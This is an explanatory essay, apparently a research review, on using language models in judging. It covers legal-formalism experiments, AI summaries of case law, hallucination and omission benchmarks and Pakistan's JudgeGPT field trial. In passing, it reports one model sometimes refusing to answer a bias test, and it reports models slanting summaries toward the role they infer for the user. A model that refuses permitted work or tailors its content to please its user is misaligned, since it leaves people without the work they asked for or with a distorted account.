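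The 52% is poor evidence of wisdom, however, because judges could have scored about half through carelessness, habit or a sense of justice. A judge who tossed a coin would have done so. So would one who always applied the law of the place of the accident, which was right in Wyoming and wrong in South Dakota, or one who always chose the state without the cap, since that state's law was correct in half of the versions.

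Other findings point to a mixture. *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, a summary by Klerman and Spamann that Lutzi (2023) published on a blog about conflicts between legal systems, mentions some bias towards plaintiffs under both the rule and the standard. It also says that judges who should have used South Dakota's standard tended to decide by the place of the accident, the rule that prevailed in America before the 1960s. This looks like ordinary error, since a judge who applies an old rule in a state that has abandoned it isn't softening the law for anybody. GPT-4.1 also got half the cases wrong, and nobody would credit it with superior wisdom for that, so the same score alone is no reason to credit judges with it.

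The test is not entirely fair to the judges either. The rule and the standard differ in form, but they also select different states' law, so a judge who simply preferred the law of the place of the accident would appear to follow rules but not standards. And under the standard, "following the law" means agreeing with Klerman and Spamann's reading of it, which is persuasive when both parties come from the same state and only the crash happened elsewhere. GPT-5's perfect score shows that it reaches the orthodox answer where there is one. The score is much weaker evidence of how GPT-5 would handle "reasonable care", where the judge still has to choose after the orthodox reasoning is done.

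Posner and Saran also argue that, since GPT-4o decided as law students do, "we are forced to conclude that GPT is a worse judge than the professionals", unless students are the better judges. But this proves too little. Judges may be far better than students at running a trial or spotting a dishonest witness and still be worse at ignoring a defendant's charm on a pure point of law, because students have just spent several years taking exams that reward ignoring it.

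If a departure from the law is wise, the judge should be able to defend it. Posner ended his lecture by saying of close cases, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". But nobody can argue about an influence that the judge leaves out of the written reasons. In the war crimes case, the judges said nothing about the defendant's character, so the losing side could not respond to its influence.

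The experiments suggest that the newest models tested are better than judges working alone under time pressure at identifying which rule applies and what it requires. Neither experiment includes a case like the hospital patient's, where the correct result is obviously harsh, so they don't show whether a model would notice the harshness. GPT-4o's treatment of sympathy suggests that it might notice but set the harshness aside, leaving the judge to see why it matters.

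### Models that reason more like ordinary people

A model's formalism also seems to depend on the task. In *Evidence of Conceptual Mastery in the Application of Rules by Large Language Models*, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025) used cases in which a rule's wording conflicts with its purpose. For instance, the wording of Hart's ban on vehicles in the park covers an ambulance, but its purpose probably doesn't. When people are asked whether someone has broken such a rule, they give weight to both wording and purpose, and all the models tested reproduced this pattern. They did so even for stories written after their training data ended, so they were not just repeating published answers.

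People rely more on a rule's text when they have to wait before answering. In a second experiment, Gemini Pro and Claude 3 shifted in a similar way when the prompt described a delay or time pressure, but GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 90B did not.

To study the standard of reasonableness, Arbel (2025) repeated three published experiments on lay judgement in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, using language models in place of people. One experiment, by the legal scholar Christopher Jaeger, varied whether people usually take a precaution and whether it is worth its cost. Textbooks tend to emphasise the cost, but what others do had more influence on the judgements of both Jaeger's participants and the models. For this experiment, Arbel collected 5,544 responses from seven models, half of them with an invented persona attached to each session to imitate the variety of a human sample.

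In the supermarket case, a model might therefore judge a forty-minute gap between inspections mostly by what other shops do. A jury may do the same, but it isn't obvious that a judge should, because a whole trade can be careless.

Models' agreement with people is also unreliable from one question to the next. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared people and models on 25 questions about what is reasonable and found that the models tracked human answers fairly well overall. But on a question about immigrant detention, a model's answer was higher than a person's in about 94% of the possible pairings. A judge who knew only that models usually agree with the public could not tell that this question was an exception.

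The models' answers also varied much less than people's, even where the averages were close. A judge deciding what is reasonable would also want to know how much people disagree, and a single confident answer doesn't show this.

### Answers that change with the question

A tool that always followed the law would be predictable, but whether language models are predictable on questions of interpretation is in dispute. In *Not Ready for the Bench*, Purushothama and colleagues (2025) asked models whether an ordinary speaker would think the words of a legal text covered a given set of facts. Changing only the format of the question could lead a model to a very different conclusion. The models' agreement with human answers was weak to moderate. *LLMs in Court*, an undated paper on GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and LLaMA, also found that minor changes to a prompt altered the legal conclusion.

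In contrast, *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) presents direct evidence that results converge across model families, settings and versions of the prompt, and finds much more disagreement among people than among models. Both findings could be right, since the studies asked different models different questions, and a set of answers can be stable overall even if a few change. But a judge has one case and usually asks once, so she can't tell from the answer whether a different format would have changed it.

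Even if several models agreed, that wouldn't settle the matter. Developers train their models on much the same text, so the models' answers aren't independent and may lean the same way for the same reason.

Arguments can also change a model's answer. Coan and Surden (2025), two American law professors who studied the use of models to interpret the US Constitution, found the output highly sensitive to counterarguments and to the wording of the prompt. Some sensitivity to argument is appropriate, because courts hear argument in order to be persuaded. It becomes a defect when the model responds to the skill or quantity of the argument rather than its merits. Judge Rodriguez suspected that his search tool chose the plaintiffs' preferred legal test because they had filed more briefs. If he was right, such a tool gives the party with more lawyers an advantage that a judge might have discounted.

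Emotional appeals also matter, at least when the model plays a juror. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) gave simulated jurors personal profiles and presented them with controversial criminal cases, each with a statement from the defendant. The jurors' early impressions persisted, and the defendant's statement could help or hurt. Their decisions followed their assigned ideology or their affinity with the defendant. The simulation left out cross-examination and jury discussion, both of which might correct a first impression. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that models are formalists by nature. A model may ignore sympathy when it plays an appeal judge deciding a point of law but respond to it when it plays a juror with political views.

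Biases also appear without such role-play. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested two versions of GPT-5 (Thinking and Instant), DeepSeek V3.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on short stories adapted from psychology experiments. The models showed less of the halo effect than people do, which here means letting someone's prestige influence how they are judged. But they showed more of the "virtuous victim" effect, the tendency to think better of people's character because someone has wronged them. Results varied between models and between runs, and Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes refused to answer. A judge who used such a tool at sentencing might be less swayed by a defendant's impressive job title but form too high an opinion of the victim.

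NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors* found that in sexual assault cases, GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were more consistent than human jurors and less likely to convict, but had the same psychological biases. This consistency can also be a drawback, because a bias shared by every copy of a model will not average out over many cases, as the quirks of individual judges might.

The most favourable result for the models comes from sentencing. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared GPT, Gemini and Claude models with 123 retired judges. Every model's sentences lay closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences did. The study treats this average as a minimal standard of accuracy, since nobody knows the correct sentence. But a program that printed the average sentence every time would score perfectly without considering the offender.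 The result is good evidence that models could reduce the differences between judges, but it does little to show that they would sentence better.

### "Landscaping" and "physically restrained"

Kevin Newsom, a judge on the federal appeals court in Atlanta, has experimented with such questions more publicly than any other judge. In *Snell* (2024), the court had to decide whether a man's insurance covered his installation of an in-ground trampoline in a client's garden. One issue was whether the work counted as "landscaping". Newsom asked ChatGPT for the word's ordinary meaning and then whether installing the trampoline fell within it. The answer was that it could. The court decided the case on another ground, but Newsom wrote a separate opinion to disclose his use of ChatGPT and to suggest that such models "might have something useful to say" about everyday meaning.

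*Deleon*, decided a few months later, involved a robber who had pointed a gun at a cashier without touching him. The sentencing guidelines call for a longer sentence if the robber "physically restrained" a victim. Dictionaries define words, not phrases, so Newsom asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini what the phrase meant, ten times each. The thirty answers differed in wording but shared a core meaning, the use of physical force or some device to limit a person's movement. Newsom found the small variations reassuring, because ordinary people's answers would also vary a little. The court upheld the longer sentence because its own precedents required it.

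Coan and Surden argue that answers to neutral-looking questions like these still contain value choices, and that using a model moves those choices to places where they are harder to see. Newsom did not ask who should win, but asking for the "ordinary meaning" already takes a side about how to read legal texts. Many courts read an unclear insurance clause against the company that wrote it. A judge following that approach would ask whether a customer could reasonably have thought that the policy covered trampolines, and would more easily answer yes. In a criminal case, a judge might resolve real doubt in the defendant's favour, or might start from the provision's purpose. If the purpose is to punish robbers for taking away a victim's freedom to move, a gun takes it away as well as a rope does. The model's definition, which refers to force and devices, excludes the gun or at least makes it a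 doubtful case.

A model's answer also depends on its developer's choices. How it interprets "landscaping" depends on whose writing the developer collected, and gardeners, homeowners and insurers may use the word differently. The developer then trains the model to give answers that people rate highly. A judge who reads thirty answers must also decide whether to rely on what they have in common or on the outliers. None of these choices is improper, and a judge makes similar ones without a model. But the parties can see which choice a judge made when she writes "I read this clause against the insurer," while they have to work it out when she cites a model's answer that landscaping includes trampolines.

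Coan and Surden write about the US Constitution, which is old, hard to amend and full of broad phrases such as "equal protection". How to read it is therefore one of the most contested political questions in the country. If a user asks a model what such a phrase means without specifying a method of interpretation, the model has to use one anyway, and the user may not realise that it did.

In Newsom's defence, judges who consult dictionaries also choose which dictionary and which definition to use, often without saying why. He also printed his questions and the answers, so anyone could see what he had done. But a dictionary doesn't apply the word to the facts. It lists several senses of "landscaping" and leaves the judge to decide whether any of them covers the trampoline, whereas ChatGPT gave an answer to that as well.

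In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) reply to Newsom and others that models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers. They find that the published experiments give brittle and often arbitrary results, and they doubt that the answers measure what judges want to know. A model's fluent statement about ordinary meaning is not a survey of how people speak, even though the model was trained on a great deal of their writing. In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen raise a similar objection to the hope that "empirical" evidence from models will reduce judges' subjective choices.

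Better tools might help with some of these problems. In *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman use Newsom's two opinions as case studies and argue that interface design affects how judges use the output. An ordinary chat window returns one answer, and Newsom saw the variation in *Deleon* only because he asked thirty times. A tool for courts could show by default how the answers vary when the question is repeated or reworded.

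Rizner argues in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* that choosing a model is a legal judgement. Lawyers have long disagreed over whether a contract is a promise that a party ought to keep or an option to perform or pay damages. Rizner, who works for a company that sells legal AI, holds that models answer such questions differently, so a court that buys a model also adopts its philosophy of contract. He recommends that users disclose their models and prompts and check important answers on several systems. Disclosure would let the losing party see that another model or prompt might have favoured her. The judge would still have to explain why the answer she accepted was right, and to do that she needs her own view of how to read the contract.

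## Can an AI summary of case law leave the judge's reasoning untouched?

A judge has to work from earlier judgments to form her own view of the law, and there are often more of these than she has time to read. An AI tool can summarise them for her, but two accurate summaries of the same judgments can lead a judge to opposite decisions. A summary can therefore influence her decision even though it only condenses what other judges have written. ChatGPT went further when it answered that landscaping could include a trampoline, because that answer applied the law to the facts.

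### Two accurate summaries of three cases

Suppose a lease lets a landlord evict a tenant whose rent is more than 14 days late. The tenant spends three weeks in hospital after an accident and pays in full when she comes home, 24 days late. She has never paid late before. The landlord asks the court to evict her.

Three decisions of an imaginary appeal court bear on the case. In *Cole*, a tenant withheld two months' rent in a dispute about repairs. The court upheld his eviction and wrote that tenants who pay late risk losing their homes, but added near the end that it was not considering tenants who were unable to pay on time. In *Marsh*, a tenant forgot to pay for the third time in a year and was three weeks late. He paid in full before the hearing, but the court upheld his eviction by two votes to one. The dissenting judge thought eviction too harsh when the landlord had lost nothing. In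 *Adeyemi*, the most recent case, a tenant paid late because a bank had frozen her account by mistake. She too paid in full before the hearing. The court refused to evict her because of the hardship eviction would cause, but called this kind of relief exceptional.

An AI tool could give the judge this strict summary:

> The appeal court has upheld eviction for late rent in two of its three decisions. In *Cole* it warned that tenants who pay late risk losing their homes. It upheld eviction again in *Marsh*, where the tenant was three weeks late and had paid in full before the hearing. In *Adeyemi* it refused to evict a tenant whose bank had frozen her account, but it called such relief exceptional.

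Or it could give her this lenient one:

> In its most recent decision, *Adeyemi*, the appeal court refused to evict a tenant who had paid late for a reason outside her control, because eviction would cause hardship. It had earlier upheld evictions in *Cole*, where the tenant chose to withhold his rent, and in *Marsh*, where the tenant forgot to pay for the third time in a year.

Nothing in either summary is false. A judge who reads only the strict one will probably treat *Marsh* as the closest precedent and lean towards eviction, since the tenant in *Marsh* was also about three weeks late and had paid in full. With the lenient summary, *Adeyemi* looks closest, because an accident is as much outside a tenant's control as a bank's mistake.

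### The choices behind a summary

The search determines which cases a summary can cover. A judge can catch an invented case by looking it up, but a missing case is much harder to notice. *Adeyemi* concerns a bank's mistake, so a search for late rent and illness might rank it low, and the tool would then summarise *Cole* and *Marsh* as if they were all the relevant law. Ho and Martin's agent kept only the top ten results of each search, which created the same risk.

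The model also has to select facts from each case. Both summaries describe the tenant in *Marsh* correctly, but they include different facts about him. The strict one includes his payment before the hearing, which makes him resemble the hospital patient, and the lenient one includes his earlier lapses, which set him apart from her. If a summary had wrongly said he was three months late, the judge could have caught the error by opening the judgment. Lawyers call the facts that a decision depended on its material facts. Judgments seldom list them, so identifying them requires interpreting why the court decided as it did.

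Stating the ratio, the part of the reasoning that binds later courts, involves a similar choice. *Adeyemi* could be read as protecting only tenants whose banks make mistakes, or every tenant who pays late for a reason outside her control. *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932) raises the same problem. The House of Lords allowed a woman to sue a manufacturer over ginger beer that she said had contained a decomposed snail. The decision could be read as covering bottled drinks, food, or manufactured goods in general, and a few years later another court applied it to woollen underpants.

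Some statements of a ratio are wrong. A summary saying that *Adeyemi* protects every tenant who pays before the hearing would contradict the judgment, in which the court called relief exceptional. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that researchers should count such errors as hallucinations even when the cited case is real, and should test whether the case supports the claim given its date, jurisdiction and procedural stage. That test would catch the overstatement, but both the narrow and the broader reading of *Adeyemi* would pass it. Choosing between them is the judge's task in the tenant's case, but the strict summary steers her towards the narrow one by mentioning only the bank.

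Exceptions and dissents are easy to leave out. Neither summary includes the sentence in *Cole* about tenants unable to pay on time, although that sentence leaves open the question the judge has to answer. Neither mentions the dissent in *Marsh*, which binds nobody but would show her that a member of the appeal court had accepted an argument much like the tenant's. Anyone who read the judgment would notice if a summary presented the dissent as the court's own view, but omitting it from a short summary isn't normally a mistake.

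The order and tone of a summary are the hardest parts to check. The strict summary opens with a count of decisions and cites *Adeyemi* last, followed by a "but", while the lenient one opens with the newest case. Both orders are normal ways to present precedents.

A user can change the content of an AI summary without meaning to, by saying who it is for. In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) had two models, OpenAI's o1 and Meta's Llama 3.3, summarise 200 judgments of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. They asked for four summaries of each judgment: one with no role specified, one for a judge, and one for a lawyer on each side. The content changed with the role, even when the prompt called for balance. In a preliminary test, another model compared o1's summaries with an expert's summary on a Swiss law blog and rated their bias from 0 to 10, based on what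 they left out. Summaries for defence lawyers and for lawyers in private disputes scored about half a point higher than those for judges.

Half a point is a small difference, and some slant was expected because the prompts for those lawyers asked for arguments that supported the client. The summaries for judges averaged about 6.5, but a model's rating on an uncalibrated scale doesn't reveal much by itself. Cho and colleagues' more useful warning is that models may learn to infer a user's role from earlier conversations without being told. A judge who was a prosecutor for twenty years, and still asks questions like one, might then receive summaries written for a prosecutor.

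A longer summary with all the missing details would serve the tenant's judge better, and it would be easy to write for three precedents. For three hundred, the tool has to omit most of those details. In the Swiss sample, judgments averaged roughly 3,000 to 4,000 words and the summaries for judges fewer than 400, so summarising even one judgment meant leaving out about nine-tenths of the text.

### How often the tools invent or omit

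Researchers first studied how often AI models invent content. Dahl and colleagues (2024) found that general-purpose models hallucinated on 58% to 88% of their questions about US federal cases, according to *TriBench-Ko* (2026). Magesh and colleagues later tested research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, along with GPT-4, and found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of responses, according to *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026). These rates are out of date because developers have since replaced the models tested.

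Newer models invent fewer cases, but the improvement hasn't been steady. In *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight successive default ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 citations. The share of invented citations fell from around 25% with early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% with a GPT-4o model from 2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The count includes only cases that don't exist or whose name and reference don't match, not real cases cited for something they don't support.

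Systems that search before they answer still make unsupported claims, and how often they do depends partly on the search method. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested four models with two search methods on questions about the EU's data protection regulation and a national civil code. Between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one claim that the evidence did not support, depending on the system and the body of law. For GPT-5's answers on the regulation, the share was 20% with one search method and 36% with the other.

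With the better search method, only 1.5% of GPT-5's separate claims about the regulation were unsupported. But each answer contained about eighteen claims, so a fifth of the answers still contained an error. A judge told that 98.5% of a tool's statements are sound could easily overestimate how many of its summaries are free of errors. Das and colleagues also found high error rates when a question rested on a false assumption, and generally fewer errors on questions written from a legal expert's standpoint than from a citizen's or an official's. But they tested research systems on legislation, so the figures don't apply directly to commercial tools that summarise case law.

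For commercial tools, the most recent comparison is more favourable. In October 2025, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) put 200 questions about US law to three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), to ChatGPT and to a group of lawyers. The four AI products scored within four points of one another, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Alexi's own press release on Business Wire reports 80% accuracy for Alexi and 71% for the lawyers. The market leaders did not take part, as Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out, so the test adds little to the earlier results for LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters.

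Vals AI defined an accurate response as "substantively correct with no incorrect elements". Both summaries in the tenant's case could plausibly meet that definition, so omissions need a separate test.

Elaraby and Litman (2025), in *ARC*, built such a test from 1,049 Canadian judgments in which annotators had marked the sentences that state the issues, reasons and conclusions. These sentences made up less than 8% of the text. Human summaries covered about 98% of the important points, while the best of eight models covered about 70%. The models were more likely to omit arguments that were scattered through a long judgment or far from its beginning and end. The sentence in *Cole* that might help the tenant is a single remark of that kind.

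All eight models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and larger current models may well do better. The human summary was also the upper limit of the test, so the test can't show what the human summarisers missed. Even so, *Improving Argument Saliency Coverage in Small LLMs for Long Legal Opinion Summarization* (2026), a follow-up by the same two researchers, found that gaps in coverage can be larger than problems of faithfulness.

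*TriBench-Ko* used more recent models and tasks drawn from the work of Korean courts. The researchers gave each of 13 models a source, such as a full judgment, and a ready-made statement about it, such as a summary. Some statements contained invented content, and others omitted something legally essential. The model had to accept or reject each one. In the table below, 1 is a perfect score and guessing would give about 0.5.

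| Model | Judging statements with invented content | Judging statements with omissions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.89 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.88 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| KT Midm 2.0 | 0.83 | 0.61 |

The models were good at rejecting texts with invented material but little better than chance at rejecting texts with omissions. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, accepted a summary of a Korean Supreme Court decision about a mortgage contract that a man had signed without the mental capacity to understand it. The summary correctly stated that the contract was void, but left out the evidence for his incapacity and the court's reasons for disagreeing with the lower court. The models did worst on lists of precedents that left out a relevant case, with an average score of 0.29.

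The models judged other people's summaries and wrote none, so these scores are not omission rates. Only 36 source items concerned omission, ten of them about precedents, and the models had to answer yes or no. In its printed sample questions, *TriBench-Ko* asks whether a summary is accurate. A model that accepts an incomplete but accurate summary has arguably answered that question correctly. The result still matters to a court, because a judge who asks a chatbot whether a summary is accurate might get the same answer.

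Studies of medical records suggest that the weakness extends beyond law. Lin (2026) reports in *OmitEHR* that omission is now the most common failure in AI summaries of patients' records. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested eight ways of using a model to check clinical notes. The checkers scored between 0.79 and 0.94 at detecting content that researchers had added or altered, but between 0.50 and 0.63 at detecting removals, where guessing would score 0.50. When a note stated a fact twice and the researchers deleted one of the statements, even the best checker scored close to chance.

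### An experiment with law students

How much summaries affect legal readers is a separate question, and the best evidence on it is more reassuring. For *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) recruited 206 students from nine US law schools in early 2022 and asked them to read three complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit. They concerned race discrimination at work, a breach of a company's operating agreement and unlawful debt collection.

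The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of four groups. The first had no AI help. The second saw a one-sentence summary in the corner of the screen. The third saw highlighting in the complaint, with darker shading on the words that had most influenced the model's summary. The fourth had both the summary and the highlighting. All the students could read the full complaint throughout. They answered factual questions about it, then rated whether the plaintiff should win and explained why.

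Highlighting cut the average time by 30%, from just over 22 minutes to under 16. The summary made no difference to speed. Students with both finished sooner than those with neither. They seemed to take longer than those with highlighting alone, but the evidence for that difference is weak. Accuracy on the factual questions was between 85% and 88% in every group. Neither kind of help changed the ratings of the plaintiff's case, the length of the explanations or the share of students who scrolled to the end.

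So a summary can leave a reader's reasoning much as it was, at least when it is one sentence long and the source is on the same screen. Nielsen and colleagues also used only summaries that two lawyers had each rated as ready for publication, a standard that 58 of the 100 candidates met. One of the three summaries states only that the defendant treated the plaintiff differently at work because of his race. It repeats an allegation the student was about to read anyway, and writing it doesn't involve choosing among precedents or stating a ratio.

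The students also had no deadline, so they were less likely to be influenced by the summary than a judge with forty files, who may never open the source. With about fifty students in each group, the experiment could rule out a medium-sized effect on accuracy but not a small one. A small effect could matter to a court that uses summaries in thousands of cases.

Highlighting, like summarizing, is selective, and a judge could skip whatever the model left unshaded, but the unshaded text stays on the page. In a companion study with the same students, the researchers found that highlighting did not change how readers divided their time among the parts of a document. In the later essay on interface design, Nielsen and colleagues recommend highlighting over summaries because a summary can omit a critical detail or strip it of the context it needs. If a model highlighted *Cole*, it might leave the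 sentence about tenants unable to pay unshaded, but a judge reading quickly could still see it.

### Law clerks already summarise for judges

Many judges relied on summaries long before AI. A clerk reads the filings and precedents and writes the judge a memo before the hearing. The memo also omits things, and a clerk can be tired, rushed or keen to please. If nobody thinks this makes the decision the clerk's, it's fair to ask why a summary from software should be more worrying. In Vals AI's test, at least one of the products scored higher than the lawyers on accuracy.

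The tenant's judge can ask her clerk whether any case went the other way, and a clerk who has read forty judgments can name the ones she set aside and explain why. It's worth asking a chat tool the same question, because a second search with different words might turn up *Adeyemi*. But the tool's explanation for omitting the case the first time is newly generated text and may not describe what happened. A clerk who is uneasy about the memo can also tell the judge, without being asked, that the tenant may have a better case than it suggests.

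A bigger difference appears when many courts use the same tool. If 200 judges have cases like the tenant's, and each has a clerk with a one-in-ten chance of missing *Adeyemi*, about 180 of the judges will learn of the case. Some of their rulings will conflict with those of the other twenty, which gives the appeal court a reason to step in. A single tool used by all 200 judges might miss only one relevant case in twenty, half the clerks' rate. But if *Adeyemi* is among the cases it misses, perhaps none of the judges will see it, and their rulings won't conflict in a way that reveals the gap. The lawyers might cite the case themselves, unless they searched with the same tool.

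The contrast isn't as sharp in practice. Clerks who went to the same few law schools and search the same databases share blind spots too. A tool's answers also vary with the wording of the question, so some of the 200 judges would probably find the case by luck. Models may also be drawing on a wider range of precedents. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases, with a median of more than 500 citations in other documents. The median was 105 for the GPT-4o model with the most varied citations. But citing a wider range of cases doesn't make a model's omissions independent from one court to the next, and nobody seems to have measured how often tools in different courts miss the same case.

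Judges also train their clerks. Over a year, a judge marks up a clerk's memos, complains that one made a dissent easy to miss, and explains why a footnote mattered. The clerk learns what the judge considers important, including that she wants to hear about cases that contradict her first reaction. A vendor trains the AI tool, mostly before the judge has seen it. If the tool also copies her writing style, as Learned Hand can, the familiar prose could make its summaries easier to trust without making its selection of cases any closer to hers.

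Over time, AI summaries might also train the judge. A judge who reads hundreds of summaries with the same headings in the same order may begin to read full judgments for whatever fits under those headings. This is speculation, but there is a practical reason from medicine to take it seriously. Lin trained a detector for omissions on summaries clinicians wrote before language models were in wide use, so that it could learn which details doctors themselves chose to keep. Courts could make similar use of old clerks' memos, which record what people in chambers thought a judge needed to know. Memos that clerks draft with AI would be much less useful for this, because they would partly reflect a model's selection.

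### When a summary is safe to use

For an AI summary to leave her reasoning untouched, the judge mainly needs to read the decisive precedents herself. The summary can help her find them and refresh her memory afterwards, but she should take the ratio of a case from the judgment. In the tenant's case, that means reading three judgments, which takes perhaps an hour or two. If there are three hundred, she can't read them all and needs another way to find out what the summary leaves out.

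The parties' briefs are the best check available on an AI summary. Each side has a reason to cite cases the other would prefer to leave out, so a judge can compare the summary with both briefs and look up every precedent that appears in only one of the three documents. In an eviction case, she can also run the search twice, asking for the best authorities for eviction and then for the best ones against it, without telling the tool which way she is leaning. In *TriBench-Ko*, leading suggestions caused models to change answers that should have stayed the same. One prompt, for example, began by asking whether the lower court's judgment wasn't more persuasive.

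Software can help with checking, provided that courts keep its limits in mind. The best citation checker that Liu and colleagues tested, an agent running GPT-5, found 84% of the errors they had planted in legal briefs, but judging by its other scores, more than half of its warnings were false alarms. Courts can tolerate this for citations because a clerk can dismiss a false alarm by looking up the case. But a second general-purpose model is a poor safeguard against omissions if it performs as badly on case law as the medical checkers did on clinical notes. Showing possible omissions to a person is more promising. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) describes a tool that does this for summaries of sworn testimony, showing the reader both facts the summary lacks and claims the testimony doesn't support.

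Before buying a tool, a court should also test it on questions for which its own clerks already know the important cases, and count how many of those cases the tool leaves out. *Generating Legal Commentaries from Case Databases via Retrieval, Clustering, and Generation* (2026) describes a project for two German state justice ministries, in which researchers used models to turn 4,555 federal court rulings into commentaries on the civil code. An expert gave the best version 4.4 out of 5 for relevance, structure and logical order, although linking statements to the right rulings was still its main weakness. Such ratings are not enough, because a commentary could earn full marks on all three criteria and still omit an important ruling.

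How much of this is necessary depends on the legal question. If the judge only wants to know how many days a tenant has to file an appeal, the most likely error is a wrong number or an outdated source, and she can check both quickly. The danger is greatest where precedents conflict or where the law sets a standard. Judges may also want help most in those cases. Nielsen and colleagues suspect that judges will turn to language models more for hard questions than for routine ones. Judge Newsom turned to one after puzzling for hours over the trampoline.

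Comparing the summary with the briefs also works only if both sides have competent lawyers. A landlord who evicts people regularly will usually have one, but a tenant just out of hospital may come to court alone. If she has never heard of *Adeyemi* and the landlord's lawyer doesn't mention it, only the judge could notice that the summary omits it.

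## What happened when judges were given AI tools in real courts?

The first large field experiment with generative AI in a national court system took place in Pakistan, where judges used a chatbot on their own cases for months. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) report in *Courts of Tomorrow* that districts with more trained judges closed more cases and that appeals did not rise. They also recorded what judges asked the chatbot to do. In about a fifth of the requests, judges asked it to do some of the judging.

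### The JudgeGPT trial

Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, and about 1.86 million cases were pending in its trial courts in 2024. Its judges have little help with research or drafting. Mehmood and colleagues worked with the Federal Judicial Academy, which trains the country's judges, to build JudgeGPT, a chatbot that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. It uses retrieval-augmented generation, with a keyword search that picks the ten best-matching passages for each question from 128,292 judgments and 943 statutes. The answer has footnotes that the judge can open to read the source.

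In standing instructions that judges could not see, the developers also described the model as an assistant for all of a judge's work, including research, summaries and drafting, and told it to cite only the cases it received from the search. The instructions printed in the paper do not tell the model to decline when a judge asks who should win.

The 1,559 judges who volunteered make up about half of Pakistan's trial judges. Mehmood and colleagues put them into three groups.

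| Group | Judges | Access to JudgeGPT | Course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | Using JudgeGPT in judicial work |
| General training | 180 | Yes | Technology and law |
| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law |

Both courses had six 90-minute evening lectures over Zoom, with homework and a final project. In the targeted course, judges practised research, summarising and drafting with the tool and learned to check its answers against the sources. The lecturer recommended using it to improve text and write summaries, but warned against asking it broad legal questions not tied to a particular statute or precedent, because it is more likely to hallucinate on those. The general course covered legal search tools, machine learning and bias in AI.

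The groups are so unequal because the Academy wanted more judges to get the tool and the training. They also started at different times. According to the trial's registered analysis plan of October 2024, *Courts of Tomorrow* (2024), 979 judges signed up in the first round. The researchers randomly chose 487 of them to start immediately, and the other 492 waited until September. All 979 received the targeted training. The remaining 580 judges, including the entire control group, began in February 2025. So it appears that none of the first 979 volunteers could have ended up in the control group, and the fairest comparison is among the 580 who started together.

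### How much judges used it

How much judges used the AI depended heavily on the type of training they received. Forty weeks after getting access, judges with targeted training had logged in nearly 60 times on average and sent more than 200 prompts, while judges with general training had logged in about 20 times and sent fewer than 50. Part of this gap came from homework, since only the targeted course set assignments that required AI. Use also declined over time, from a peak of 692 monthly JudgeGPT users in March 2025 to 234 in May 2026, out of 1,531 people with accounts.

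Judges in the control group also used AI. In a follow-up survey, 55% of them said they used generative AI at least once or twice a week, and detection software classified about 15% of the text in the control group's opinions as AI-generated. The trial therefore compares JudgeGPT with the tools judges had already found for themselves, probably ChatGPT for many, and provides little evidence about how either compares with judging without AI. Targeted training raised the share of frequent users by 13 percentage points overall. Among the judges who started at the same time as the control group, the increase was about 8 points and not statistically significant.

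### Did the courts resolve more cases?

Pakistan's court statistics count closed cases by district, so Mehmood and colleagues could not see how many cases each judge closed. They calculated what share of each district's judges had started the targeted training in March 2024, and checked whether the number of closed cases rose more that year in districts with a larger share. They estimate 1,848 extra closed cases a year in a district with the median share of trained judges, about 20%, which is 6.3% of the average district's total of about 29,200 cases. The estimate stayed positive when they left out one region at a time.

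This is the trial's best-known result, but it doesn't come from comparing the three groups, because the statistics end in December 2024, two months before the control group and the general-training group began. The judges who were waiting got the tool in September. *Courts of Tomorrow* (2024), an earlier version of the plan filed that April, would have kept them waiting until November, when the researchers meant to take their final measurements. The calculation doesn't count the September starters in each district's share of trained judges. Districts with many March starters probably had many September starters too. The calculation may therefore attribute extra cases closed by the September group to the March group, which would make the effect per trained judge look larger than it was.

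A more serious problem is that only the order in which judges went was random, not the number who volunteered in each district. A well-run court with energetic judges might produce many volunteers and also be clearing its backlog for other reasons. Mehmood and colleagues found no significant differences between districts beforehand, which is reassuring. But in 2024 the number of cases closed nationally rose by half, from 3.3 million to nearly 5 million, far more than 487 judges with a chatbot could account for. Whatever caused that rise could easily have been stronger in some districts than in others. If it was strongest where many judges had volunteered, its effect would be wrongly counted as JudgeGPT's.

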